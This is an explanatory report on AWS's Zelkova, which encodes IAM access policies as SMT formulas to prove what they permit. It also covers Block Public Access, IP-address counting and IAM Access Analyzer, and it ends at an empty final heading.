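# AWS Zelkova: checking cloud access policies with SMT solvers

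## AWS access policies and how they were checked before Zelkova

Zelkova is a program that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses to work out what an access policy permits. An access policy is a document that states who may do what to a cloud resource, such as a store of files, and under which conditions. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula true. The result covers every possible request. AWS described the system publicly in 2018 and has since applied the same kind of reasoning to the output of language models.

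A mistake in a policy can expose everything it protects. Byron Cook, who founded the AWS group that built Zelkova, made this point in a 2018 talk. According to High Scalability's notes on the talk, *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?*, only Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system that evaluates policies, stands between a customer's data and an attacker.

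### The policy language

Customers write policies in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. The policy below is for a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's storage service, S3. It adapts an example from the 2018 paper that introduced Zelkova, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues.

```
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
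      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::course-files/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-111bbb222" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/students" },
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::course-files/answers.pdf"
    }
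  ]
}
```

A policy is a list of statements, each with an effect of either Allow or Deny. The principal is the user, role, account or service that makes the request; an asterisk covers everyone. The action is the operation, here reading a file. The resource is the thing acted on, identified by its full AWS name, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a question mark for exactly one. An optional condition covers the circumstances of the request, which in this policy must come from one virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's own network inside AWS. The policy therefore lets anyone on the university's network read the course files, except that students cannot read the answers.

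When a request arrives, AWS gathers its principal, action, resource and circumstances and compares them with the policy. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user, who starts with full access. To override this default, a request must match at least one Allow statement and no Deny statement. The order of the statements does not matter.

AWS can therefore refuse a request in two ways, and only one of them can be reversed by adding an Allow statement. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* illustrates this with a policy that allows all IAM actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies all those whose names end in "Report". Creating a policy matches neither statement, so AWS refuses it, but a new Allow statement for that action would permit it. GetOrganizationsAccessReport matches both statements, and AWS refuses it however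 many Allow statements are added.

This rule makes policies hard to read, because the effect of an Allow statement depends on every Deny statement that might overlap with it. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, use a policy with three statements:

- Allow any request from the network vpc-a or the network vpc-b.
- Allow any request from the organisation o-2.
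- Deny any request from vpc-b, unless it comes from the organisation o-1.

If a member of o-2 makes a request from vpc-b, AWS refuses it even though both Allow statements match. A member of o-1 has access from vpc-b, but not from a network that the policy doesn't mention. A reviewer who approved the statements one at a time would believe that everyone on vpc-b had access, when only members of o-1 do. The paper describes policy verification as not compositional, meaning that statements that look correct individually may not form a correct policy.

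Negation can lead to mistakes even within a single statement. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference*, a statement can use NotPrincipal, NotAction or NotResource in place of Principal, Action or Resource. AWS's security blog describes a bucket owner who wants to exclude one principal and writes a statement that allows everyone except that principal. The statement keeps that principal out but also gives access to everyone else, including anonymous users. The owner needed an explicit Deny.

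### Pattern searches, single requests and enumeration

Before Zelkova, some AWS customers guarded against such mistakes by searching the text of their policies for risky patterns, especially a wildcard in the principal. This search is easy to run and catches real errors, but it also raises false alarms. For example, the course policy above has an asterisk for its principal but allows access only from the university's network. The search can also miss real exposures, because a statement that admits everyone except one principal need not contain a wildcard principal.

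The 2018 paper by Backes and colleagues gives two policies that look nearly identical but grant different access. Each lets any principal send messages to a queue on the condition that the message's source is a particular topic. The first policy writes the condition with the operator `ArnEquals`, the second with `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, which is also satisfied when the request has no source. Anyone can therefore send a message to the second queue by omitting the source, while the first policy rejects such requests. Searching for wildcard principals doesn't distinguish the policies, since it flags both, or neither if the search excludes statements with conditions. An engineer could add a special rule for `ForAllValues`, then another for `NotPrincipal`, but would gradually be rewriting the language's semantics as a list of exceptions, with no way to tell when the list was complete.

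Testing avoids this problem because it uses the real evaluation rule. In AWS's IAM Policy Simulator, a customer describes a request and learns whether AWS would allow it. The result is reliable only for that request. Someone testing the open queue would naturally try a message from the right topic, which succeeds, and one from a wrong topic, which fails, and conclude that the condition works. A request with no source would expose the fault, but a tester who thought to try one would probably not have written the faulty condition.

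Trying every request would close that gap, and some customers attempted it, but there are too many possible requests. Backes and colleagues counted 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme. Those two fields alone combine into roughly 3 × 10⁵⁰ requests. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that AWS's engine has to make about a billion authorization decisions a second. At that rate, checking all of them would take some 10³⁴ years, and nobody could read all the results.

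*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk whose presenters had built their own simplified version of Zelkova, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. That may well be right for a company with a modest number of policies in a familiar style, since a good set of patterns will catch most of its engineers' mistakes. But AWS wanted to tell customers that a bucket without a warning refuses all public requests, and it could not support that claim with a method that catches only most mistakes.

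### Proof by satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The theories are rules for particular kinds of data, such as numbers or strings of text, and they give operations like addition or "begins with" their usual meaning inside the formula.

AWS explains the use of such a solver with the claim that x + y > x − y for all x and y. To test the claim, the solver looks for values that satisfy its opposite, x + y ≤ x − y. It finds, for example, x = 5 and y = −1, which make the left side 4 and the right side 6. This pair is a counterexample, so the claim is false.

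The claim can be repaired by adding an assumption: if y > 0, then x + y > x − y. Now a counterexample would have to satisfy two things together:

y > 0 and x + y ≤ x − y

Subtracting x from both sides of the inequality gives y ≤ −y, so 2y ≤ 0 and therefore y ≤ 0, which contradicts y > 0. The formula is unsatisfiable, so the repaired claim holds for every x and y. The algebra proves this without testing individual values. The same method works for text, and for text and numbers together. If the claim is that appending string b to string a always gives a string longer than a, the solver refutes it by making b empty.

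"No outsider can read this bucket" is also a claim about all cases. It means that for every request, if the request comes from an outsider and asks to read, the policy does not allow it. A counterexample would be a request that satisfies all of the following:

outsider(request) ∧ read(request) ∧ allowed(request)

where ∧ means "and". For the owner who tried to shut out one principal, "allowed" comes to this: the resource is the bucket, and the principal is anyone but the excluded one. An anonymous reader fits every part. The formula is satisfiable, and the satisfying values describe an actual request that would get through, which is a good deal more useful to the owner than a bare warning.

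For the course bucket, an outsider is anyone whose request does not come from vpc-111bbb222. The only Allow statement requires the request to come from vpc-111bbb222. No request can meet both conditions, whatever its principal and whichever file it asks for, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that the policy allows no outsider's request, even though there are too many possible requests to check one by one.

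An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails. Pattern searches are unsound in this sense, and so is inferring from a few successful tests that a property holds for the whole policy. A sound tool need not always reach a verdict. No tool can correctly decide for every program whether it terminates. Cook, who had earlier researched termination proofs, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that he let his tool sometimes return no answer, and worked to make that rare enough for the tool to be useful. A sound policy checker can likewise return "unknown".

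Soundness depends on the formula accurately representing how AWS evaluates a request, which was hard to ensure. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook cites the details of AWS's policy semantics as an example of how hard it is for groups of people to agree on rules and their interpretation. The evaluation rule described above is accurate only for a single policy considered alone. Barnett and colleagues show that when a bucket's policy and a policy in the requester's own account both apply to a request, separate verdicts on the two policies cannot simply be combined into the right answer. They also checked their model against the real engine on a large set of test cases. The solver covers all requests, but only in the model, so tests are still needed as evidence that the model matches the engine.

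### Earlier solvers for policies

Researchers had used solvers to check access policies before AWS did. In *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, Hughes and Bultan (2008) worked on XACML, a standard language for access policies that can combine the rules of many applications into one large policy. They defined what it means for one policy to be more or less restrictive than another, and translated each comparison into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the relation fails. They then checked the formula with a SAT solver, which is simpler than an SMT solver and whose variables can only be true or false.

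There are infinitely many strings and whole numbers, so Hughes and Bultan had to limit how many values the analysis considered to encode them as true-or-false variables. The analysis misses errors that appear only beyond that limit, which is why Backes and colleagues call the method unsound. Hughes and Bultan had acknowledged this limitation, adding that a large enough bound removes it when the policy's domain is finite and its functions are simple. Zelkova relies on their idea of comparing two policies by looking for a request that one allows and the other denies.

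Microsoft used the same technique to check its network rules. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) describes SecGuru, a tool that automatically validates the rules that decide which machines in a data centre can reach which others. It replaced reviews in which engineers worked through what-if questions by hand. Microsoft first used it to catch errors in updates to firewall policies in its Azure data centres. SecGuru represents network rules as strings of bits and checks them with an SMT solver. Bits suit internet addresses, which have a fixed length, but an AWS policy also contains names of any length with wildcards in them, and a solver has to reason about text to handle those.

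### The Automated Reasoning Group

Byron Cook joined Amazon in December 2014, according to TWIML AI's biography *Byron Cook*, or in 2015, according to Columbia Engineering. Cook suspects that AWS saw little risk in hiring one person. He told Software Engineering Daily that he talked to colleagues, read documentation and listed the top 20 security concerns and close calls. He picked four or five that his past work might help with, and hired a few friends. One of the concerns he picked was the semantics of AWS policies. The others included virtual networks, low-level code such as cryptography, and the protocols that many machines use to share secrets.

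Cook told AWS in an interview that he called the team the Automated Reasoning Group because he wanted to automate all of the reasoning in formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove properties of systems. A colleague advised him to replace grand projects with a "moonshot ladder", delivering something small and useful every three to six months. In *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS*, Moy put the group at more than twenty people in 2018 and quoted Cook as reporting that calls from AWS services to its tools had grown by four orders of magnitude during 2017.

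Policies were a promising place to start because the policy language has no loops and, as Backes and colleagues point out, no arithmetic. Loops cause much of the difficulty in proving things about ordinary programs, since they may run any number of times or never stop. A policy is already close to a formula, and the group's task was to write that formula down exactly.

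## How Zelkova turned a policy into a formula, 2018

The 2018 paper by Backes and colleagues expresses the rule for evaluating a policy as a single formula. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the policy's Allow statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on are its Deny statements, the policy allows a request exactly when the following is true:

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Refusal by default needs no extra clause, because a request that matches no Allow statement makes the first bracket false.

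Each statement is itself a formula about the request's principal p, action a and resource r:

(p matches a listed principal) ∧ (a matches a listed action) ∧ (r matches a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds)

Several values in one field are alternatives, so a statement that lists two files matches a request for either. Several conditions must all hold, though each of them may list alternative values. A field that contains only an asterisk matches everything, so Zelkova can leave it out. Barnett and colleagues mention this optimisation in their 2025 account of the encoding, which AWS had by then used in production for more than seven years. The Allow statement of the course policy above becomes:

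a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ r begins with "arn:aws:s3:::course-files/" ∧ vpcExists ∧ vpc = "vpc-111bbb222"

where vpcExists is true if the request carries a source network at all.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. AWS calls this a counterintuitive trick, since comparing policies is a harder problem than deciding whether one of them is public, but a general method for the harder problem also solves the easier one. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with two policies for a university course. Policy X has two Allow statements:

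- Students can read the exam.
- Teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers.

Policy Y has one Allow statement and one Deny statement:

- Anyone can read everything in the course folder.
- Students cannot read the answers.

Written as formulas, with "tas" for the teaching assistants, they are:

```
X0:  r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∧ p = "students" ∧ a = "getObject"
X1:  (r = "cs240/Answer.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf") ∧
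     p = "tas" ∧ a = "getObject"
X:   X0 ∨ X1

Y0:  r begins with "cs240/" ∧ a = "getObject"
Y1:  r = "cs240/Answer.pdf" ∧ p = "students" ∧ a = "getObject"
Y:   Y0 ∧ ¬Y1
```

X is no more permissive than Y if Y allows every request that X allows, written X ⇒ Y ("X implies Y"). A counterexample is a request that X allows and Y refuses, so the solver searches for values that satisfy X ∧ ¬Y. Y refuses a request only if Y0 is false or Y1 is true.

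X allows a request only if X0 or X1 is true. If X0 is true, a student wants to read the exam. The exam is in the folder, so Y0 is true, and it is not the answer file, so Y1 is false. If X1 is true, an assistant wants one of two files. Both are in the folder, so Y0 is true, and the principal is not "students", so Y1 is false. Y allows the request in both cases, so X ∧ ¬Y is unsatisfiable and X implies Y.

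In the other direction, the solver looks for values that satisfy Y ∧ ¬X, and it can find some:

p = "visitor", a = "getObject", r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

The file is in the folder and the visitor is not a student, so Y allows the request. X refuses it because X allows access only to students and assistants. Y therefore does not imply X. Backes and colleagues also point out that Y lets students and assistants read a file called ClassRoster.pdf, while X does not. Y makes the whole folder public, and its Deny statement does not keep the answers from students, because a student who sends the request without signing in no longer has the principal "students".

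The two checks together give one of four results for any policies P and Q:

| P ∧ ¬Q | Q ∧ ¬P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | P is less permissive |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | P is more permissive |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | P and Q are equivalent |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | P and Q are incomparable |

In 2018 users received only this result from a comparison. The solver had found a request like the visitor's, but Zelkova did not show it to the user, and Backes and colleagues listed showing such requests as future work. If the solvers ran out of time, or the policy contained something Zelkova could not translate, Zelkova returned "unknown".

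A result of "more permissive" also doesn't show how much more. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, an open-source tool that uses the same formulas but counts the requests that satisfy them. One of the paper's cases is a policy for AWS's own support systems. In December 2021, AWS added several actions to the policy and mistakenly included GetObject, which reads the contents of files. A comparison with the old version would have returned "more permissive", as everyone expected after an addition. In a simplified model of the policy, Quacky counted 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ allowed requests with GetObject and 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ without it. The difference is only a fifth of the larger count, which would hardly alert a reviewer who didn't already suspect GetObject. Comparing the new version with a rule against reading files would have been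 a better safeguard.

### Rules written as policies

Zelkova's users write such rules in the policy language itself, so they need not learn a second notation. Suppose the university decides that only requests from its own network may read course files. The administrator writes a policy that allows as much as the rule permits:

- Allow getObject if the request comes from vpc-111bbb222.
- Allow every other action, from anywhere.

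This policy is an upper bound. Nobody attaches it to a bucket, and Zelkova only checks whether a real policy implies it. A counterexample would be a request that the real policy allows and the bound refuses. The bound refuses only getObject requests from outside the university's network, so any counterexample is the kind of access that the administrator wanted to rule out. Policy Y fails this check, and the version with the network condition passes.

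A lower bound instead lists requests that must succeed, and Zelkova checks whether the bound implies the real policy. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, used this kind of check to confirm that a new customer's policy gave the service the permissions it needed.

Checking a policy against a bound detects only the kinds of access that the bound's author thought to rule out. For example, the second statement of the university's bound permits all writes, so a bucket whose files anyone could overwrite would pass the check.

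### Wildcards, addresses and missing values

Most of a policy is text, and much of the difficulty comes from its wildcards. For patterns with one or two asterisks, Zelkova uses three simple operations on strings: whether a string begins with, ends with or contains another. The pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes:

r begins with "cs2" ∧ r contains "/Exam"

Backes and colleagues had to account for strings in which the text before a wildcard overlaps the text after it. A string that matches the pattern `ab*bc` must begin with "ab" and end with "bc". The string "abc" meets both conditions because its single b is counted twice, but it does not match the pattern, so Zelkova also requires that the string is not "abc".

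This method fails for patterns with three asterisks. The pattern `a*b*c*d` would become "begins with a, contains b, contains c, ends with d", which the string "acbd" satisfies even though its b and c are in the wrong order. For these patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for describing sets of strings. It also needs them when one condition on a value ignores case and another does not. Zelkova could convert all the text to lower case if every condition ignored case, but here that would break the case-sensitive comparison. Instead it writes the case-insensitive condition as a pattern such as `[uU][pP]`, which accepts either form of each letter.

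Internet addresses are simpler, because the older kind, IPv4, always has 32 bits. A policy writes a range of them as an address and a number of significant bits. In 11.22.33.0/24, the first 24 bits are fixed and the last eight can be anything. Zelkova sets the free bits of the request's address to zero with a mask and compares what is left:

ip & 255.255.255.0 = 11.22.33.0

where & keeps a bit if the mask has a 1 in that position. The address 11.22.33.7 becomes 11.22.33.0 and passes. For the wider range 11.22.0.0/16, the formula is:

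ip & 255.255.0.0 = 11.22.0.0

Any address that satisfies the first formula has 11.22 as its first 16 bits, so it also satisfies the second. The solver can therefore prove, without listing any addresses, that a policy for the 256 addresses in the narrow range is less permissive than one for the 65,536 in the wide range.

A request may also lack the value that a condition refers to. Zelkova therefore gives each such value a second variable, which is true if the value is present and false otherwise. An ordinary condition requires the value to be present and to match. A condition whose operator ends in `IfExists` requires a match only if the value is present.

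This distinction accounts for the two message queues described earlier, one of which was open to the world. Their conditions translate as follows:

```
ArnEquals:               sourceExists ∧ source = "mytopic"
ForAllValues:ArnEquals:  sourceExists ⇒ source = "mytopic"
```

If a message has no source, sourceExists is false. This makes the first formula false and the second true, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Zelkova's built-in check for queues that anyone can use therefore reported the second queue as open and the first as closed. Nobody had to write a special case for `ForAllValues`, because the operator's ordinary translation already covered it.

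AWS designed `ForAllValues` for data that can have several values at once, such as the tags in a request. The condition holds if the policy lists every value in the request, and a request with no values has none that could break the rule. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* still describes this behaviour, warns that it can make an Allow statement too permissive, and recommends adding a `Null` condition that requires the value to be present. For the open queue, that would give:

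sourceExists ∧ (sourceExists ⇒ source = "mytopic")

which is true in exactly the same cases as the formula for the closed queue.

The encoding also admits some requests that could never happen. Eiers and colleagues point out that earlier work, including the 2018 paper, left out which kinds of resource each action can apply to. A solver might return a counterexample in which someone lists the contents of a single file, although only a bucket has contents. This can cause a false alarm, but it can't invalidate a proof, because a proof that no request breaks a rule covers all the real requests as well as the impossible ones.

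### Why a hard problem is usually quick

Backes and colleagues state that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves every instance of them in a reasonable time.

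The problem is difficult because one string must match many patterns. A computer can check a string against a single pattern with a finite automaton, a machine that reads the string one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. To find a string that matches several patterns, the computer may have to run all their automata together and consider every combination of states. Two automata with 20 states each have 400 combinations, and ten such automata have about ten trillion.

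Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes*, show that the difficulty of the problem depends on the kind of pattern. For patterns of fixed text separated by asterisks, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Once "not" can be applied to the patterns, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard. Zelkova needs "not" for every Deny statement and for the ¬Q in every comparison.

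These results are for the worst inputs, which customers seldom write. Backes and colleagues timed one million randomly selected questions, both comparisons and built-in checks. Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy, build the formula and assemble the reply.

Zelkova ran three solvers in parallel and took the first answer. Z3 came from Microsoft and CVC4 from university researchers, while Z3Automata was AWS's own extension of Z3. Backes and colleagues recorded which was fastest on another two million randomly selected checks, half of them satisfiable and half unsatisfiable:

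| Fastest solver | Unsatisfiable checks | Satisfiable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

Z3Automata never finished first on an unsatisfiable check. In the experience of Backes and colleagues, these checks were always unsatisfiable because of a contradiction among the simple string constraints. For example, a request cannot come from both inside and outside the university's network, whatever the wildcards in the rest of the policy match. Z3 and CVC4 find such contradictions quickly. A satisfiable formula takes more work because the solver has to find values that fit every part of it, including the complicated patterns.

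AWS kept Z3Automata for cases where the other two solvers, Z3 and CVC4, might never finish. Both handle equations between strings, a more general problem than matching patterns, and they can get stuck on questions that look easy. Neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first pattern only adds the requirement that a `b` immediately follow the `a`. Small changes in how Zelkova wrote a formula could also keep a solver from ever finishing a question it could otherwise answer quickly.

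Z3Automata converts each regular expression into an automaton, shrinks it to the smallest equivalent one, and combines automata to represent "and", "or" and "not". The conversion can be slow, but it always ends. Z3Automata's 525 wins amount to about one in 1,900 satisfiable checks. Zelkova was handling between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day, so there could be thousands of such cases daily. Without Z3Automata, many of them would have ended in "unknown".

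### Rebuilding Zelkova outside AWS

The paper gave enough detail for others to build similar systems. Stedi, a company that stores and processes business data on AWS, wanted to prove that its employees could not reach customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system based on Z3 that takes most of its encodings from Backes and colleagues. The system compares each role's permissions with a set of sensitive actions. Apart from a few degenerate cases, a role is "allowed" if it can perform all of them, "prohibited" if none, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

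In a test for reading and writing files, Stedi's engineers expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. The system also found one inconclusive role, which could read files in any bucket but not write them. Jeon and colleagues report that the inconclusive category led to the most improvements in their policies.

Stedi simplified the method in two ways. It encoded every wildcard as a regular expression, which avoided the trouble with overlaps but was slower. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median time was 58 milliseconds and 90% finished in under 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the engineers had seen other cases take a minute or more. These times exclude reading and parsing the policy, which AWS's figures include. The two sets of policies were too different for a fair comparison, but Stedi measured a slowdown as wildcards increased, which suggests that AWS was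 right to use the simpler string operations where it could. Stedi also left out conditions, so its system could not have told the two message queues apart.

The 2022 talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, given at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, also drew on the 2018 paper. Its presenters wrote a simplified policy parser that uses an SMT solver to determine which of two policies is more permissive. They said formal guarantees were probably unnecessary for this problem, but encouraged companies to use tools like Zelkova, especially on policies not yet in force. According to Datadog's *Highlights from fwd:cloudsec and re:Inforce 2022* (2022), researchers from the security company WithSecure used the same conference to release IAMSpy, an open-source tool that builds on Zelkova's ideas.

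Simple checks can now catch two of the errors AWS used to demonstrate Zelkova in 2018, which gives the objection some support. AWS's *IAM policy validation check reference* now includes a warning for any policy that uses `ForAllValues` with data that can have only one value, as the queue's policy does. Another warning covers an Allow statement with `NotPrincipal`, which the bucket owner used by mistake when trying to shut out one principal. Both checks look for a known pattern and need no solver.

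But someone had to understand each trap before writing the rule for it, and the reference has grown to well over a hundred checks. The rule for `ForAllValues` also misses part of the problem. If a policy applies the operator to tags, which can have several values, and lacks the `Null` condition, a request without tags gets through in the same way, but the warning doesn't cover this case. The rule can also raise false alarms. If the queue's policy had a Deny statement for messages with no source, the queue would be safe, but its condition would still match the warning's description. The solver handles all three cases correctly with one translation of the operator because it analyzes the whole policy.

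The talk's other criticism is harder to answer. Its presenters argued that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that Zelkova's comparisons make broad specifications difficult to write. The university's bound is difficult to write because its author must remember to allow every action that the rule is not about, and it is weak because it lets public writes through. AWS partly addressed this by writing the most common specifications itself. The owner of the open queue did not have to define "open to the world", because Zelkova had a built-in check for it.

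## From public-bucket warnings to a billion queries a day, 2018 to 2026

In 2017 the S3 console began to mark exposed buckets with a "Public" label, but owners still had to notice the label and fix the policy. In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, which can reject a public policy. According to the launch announcement, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, Zelkova determines which policies are public.

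Block Public Access has four settings, two for policies and two for access control lists, a separate way of sharing files. One policy setting rejects any new policy that is public. The other leaves an existing public policy in place but lets only AWS services and the owner's account access the bucket. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* gives the example of a bucket shared with a second account. If the owner adds a statement open to everyone, the whole policy becomes public and the second account loses access until the owner removes that statement. Since April 2023 AWS has turned on Block Public Access for all new buckets.

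### What counts as public

AWS wanted customers to turn on this protection with one click, so it could not ask them to specify who should have access. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) adds that the definition of "public" had to match customers' intuitions and be precise enough for a proof. AWS therefore infers from the policy itself whom the customer trusts, then checks whether anyone else has access.

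Only some restrictions count as evidence of trust. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* contrasts account numbers with first names: somebody owns and controls account 111122223333, but nobody controls the name "Andrew". One of its examples is a policy that admits only users who meet all of these conditions:

- They have the username Alice and a tag for the finance department.
- They belong to some AWS organisation.
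- They use two-factor authentication and a secure connection.
- They connect from the address 10.20.30.40 inside a private network.

The policy is public, because a stranger can create a user called Alice in his own account and arrange everything else on the list. A policy that admits everyone in one named organisation is not public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

The documentation lists the values that can make a policy non-public, including accounts, organisations and private networks. These values must be fixed, so a policy that admits any network matching `vpc-*` is public, while one that admits only `vpc-91237329` is not. The course policy at the start of this report is non-public for the same reason, despite the asterisk in its principal.

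Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Block Public Access*, call the property Trust Safety. A policy has it if the following is unsatisfiable:

allowed(request) ∧ ¬trusted(request)

Solving this formula for every policy would be too slow, so the tool first reduces the policy to a much smaller "residual" policy that covers only untrusted access. Usually this step alone shows that no such access exists, so the tool doesn't need a solver. It does need one for other policies, such as one that allows everyone to read a bucket but denies everyone outside one organisation. That policy isn't public, but proving this requires working out how the two statements interact.

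The definition does not cover access granted to the wrong party. If an owner mistypes an account number and shares a bucket with a stranger's account, the policy still names a fixed account, so it does not count as public.

### Counting internet addresses

Internet addresses did not fit this definition well. A policy can list only a negligible fraction of the possible account numbers, but IPv4 has only 2³² addresses. A company may own and trust a block such as 19.0.0.0/8, which contains 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses. There are only 256 blocks of that size, so a policy that listed enough of them would open the bucket to the whole internet.

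After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat a policy as public if it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ IPv4 addresses (one /8 block), not counting access that the policy limits to some other trusted party. For IPv6, the documented limit is a /32 range.

An SMT solver determines whether a suitable address exists, not how many there are. Quacky, the counting tool described earlier, took more than 100 seconds on average even for simple policies, while Block Public Access has a limit of three seconds. D’Antoni and colleagues avoid counting individual addresses by sorting them into groups that the policy treats alike. Their example comes down to three statements:

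- Allow users named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7.
- Allow users named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7.
- Deny everyone from 14.0.0.0/8.

The first range covers all addresses that begin with 14 or 15, and the second all those that begin with 20 or 21. The Deny statement separates 14 from 15, which leaves three groups. Within each group the policy treats all addresses the same way, so the solver needs to check only one of them:

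```
  (if some request from 14.0.0.0 is allowed then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if some request from 15.0.0.0 is allowed then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if some request from 20.0.0.0 is allowed then 2^25 else 0)
> 2^24
```

The policy denies every request from the first group. It allows Alice's requests from the second and Bob's from the third. That makes a total of 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ addresses, or about 50 million, so the policy is public.

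One of Zelkova's newer solvers, NFA2SAT, cannot do this addition. For its benefit, D’Antoni and colleagues work out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. Here the third group is enough by itself, and so are the first two together:

(allowed(14.0.0.0) ∧ allowed(15.0.0.0)) ∨ allowed(20.0.0.0)

In a test on 700,000 policies that contained internet addresses, the version with addition took more than three seconds on 13 policies, and the version without it did so on seven. Both took eight milliseconds on average.

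### From a verdict to a list of findings

Block Public Access checks a single rule, written by AWS. Customers who wanted to check a different rule still had to write it as a policy, and got back only a yes or no. With IAM Access Analyzer, launched on 2 December 2019, they no longer have to start by writing a rule. Gacek explains in *Access Control Verification for Everyone* that the tool first finds what is true of a policy, and the customer then decides which of those things are intended.

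The customer therefore gets a list of findings, each identifying a party with access to a resource. In 2020, Backes and colleagues set three requirements for the list. It must be sound, meaning that every request the policy allows falls under some finding. It must be precise, because "everyone has access" would be a sound summary of any policy. It must also be short enough for a person to read.

Their example is the three-statement policy described earlier, which allows the networks vpc-a and vpc-b and the organisation o-2, but denies vpc-b to everyone outside the organisation o-1. Access Analyzer collects the values that the policy mentions and adds "any other" for each field. This gives nine combinations, which Zelkova can check one at a time:

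| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **vpc-a** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **vpc-b** | allowed | refused | refused |
| **Any other network** | refused | allowed | refused |

Listing the five allowed combinations would be correct but needlessly long. The organisation makes no difference to requests from vpc-a, for instance. Access Analyzer reduces the list to three findings:

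- Requests from vpc-a have access.
- Requests from o-2 have access.
- Requests from vpc-b and o-1 have access.

The second finding is slightly too broad because it covers requests from o-2 that come through vpc-b, which the policy refuses. An exact finding would be "o-2, except from vpc-b", but AWS decided that such exceptions would make findings harder to judge. The simplification can only overstate access, so if a reviewer considers all three findings acceptable, everything the policy allows is acceptable.

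The algorithm, called stratified predicate abstraction, starts with the broadest possible finding and narrows it only where necessary. At each step, Zelkova checks whether the policy allows a request that fits the candidate finding but none of the narrower ones below it. If so, the candidate stays on the list. If not, the algorithm replaces it with narrower candidates, each of which fixes one more value. The example takes six checks:

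| Candidate finding | Requests that Zelkova checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | other network, other organisation | refused, so narrow it |
| vpc-a | vpc-a, other organisation | allowed, so keep it |
| vpc-b | vpc-b, other organisation | refused, so narrow it |
| o-1 | other network, o-1 | refused, so narrow it |
| o-2 | other network, o-2 | allowed, so keep it |
| vpc-b and o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | allowed, so keep it |

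Narrowing vpc-b also produces the candidate "vpc-b and o-2". The policy denies this combination, but the algorithm does not check it because the finding for o-2 already covers it. Backes and colleagues prove that the final list always covers every allowed request and contains no redundant findings.

They tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complicated policies from a random sample of 1,387 in use. All but one took less than 430 milliseconds per finding. For 64% of the policies, the list had at most a fifth as many findings as were possible. The test did not measure whether people judge the findings correctly.

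To avoid listing every employee with ordinary access, Access Analyzer treats the customer's account, or a whole organisation, as a zone of trust and reports only access from outside it. The customer archives findings about intended access and edits the policy to remove unintended access. If a typing error adds a stranger's account to a policy, that account now appears as a finding, although someone still has to recognise that the account number is wrong.

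### A billion queries a day

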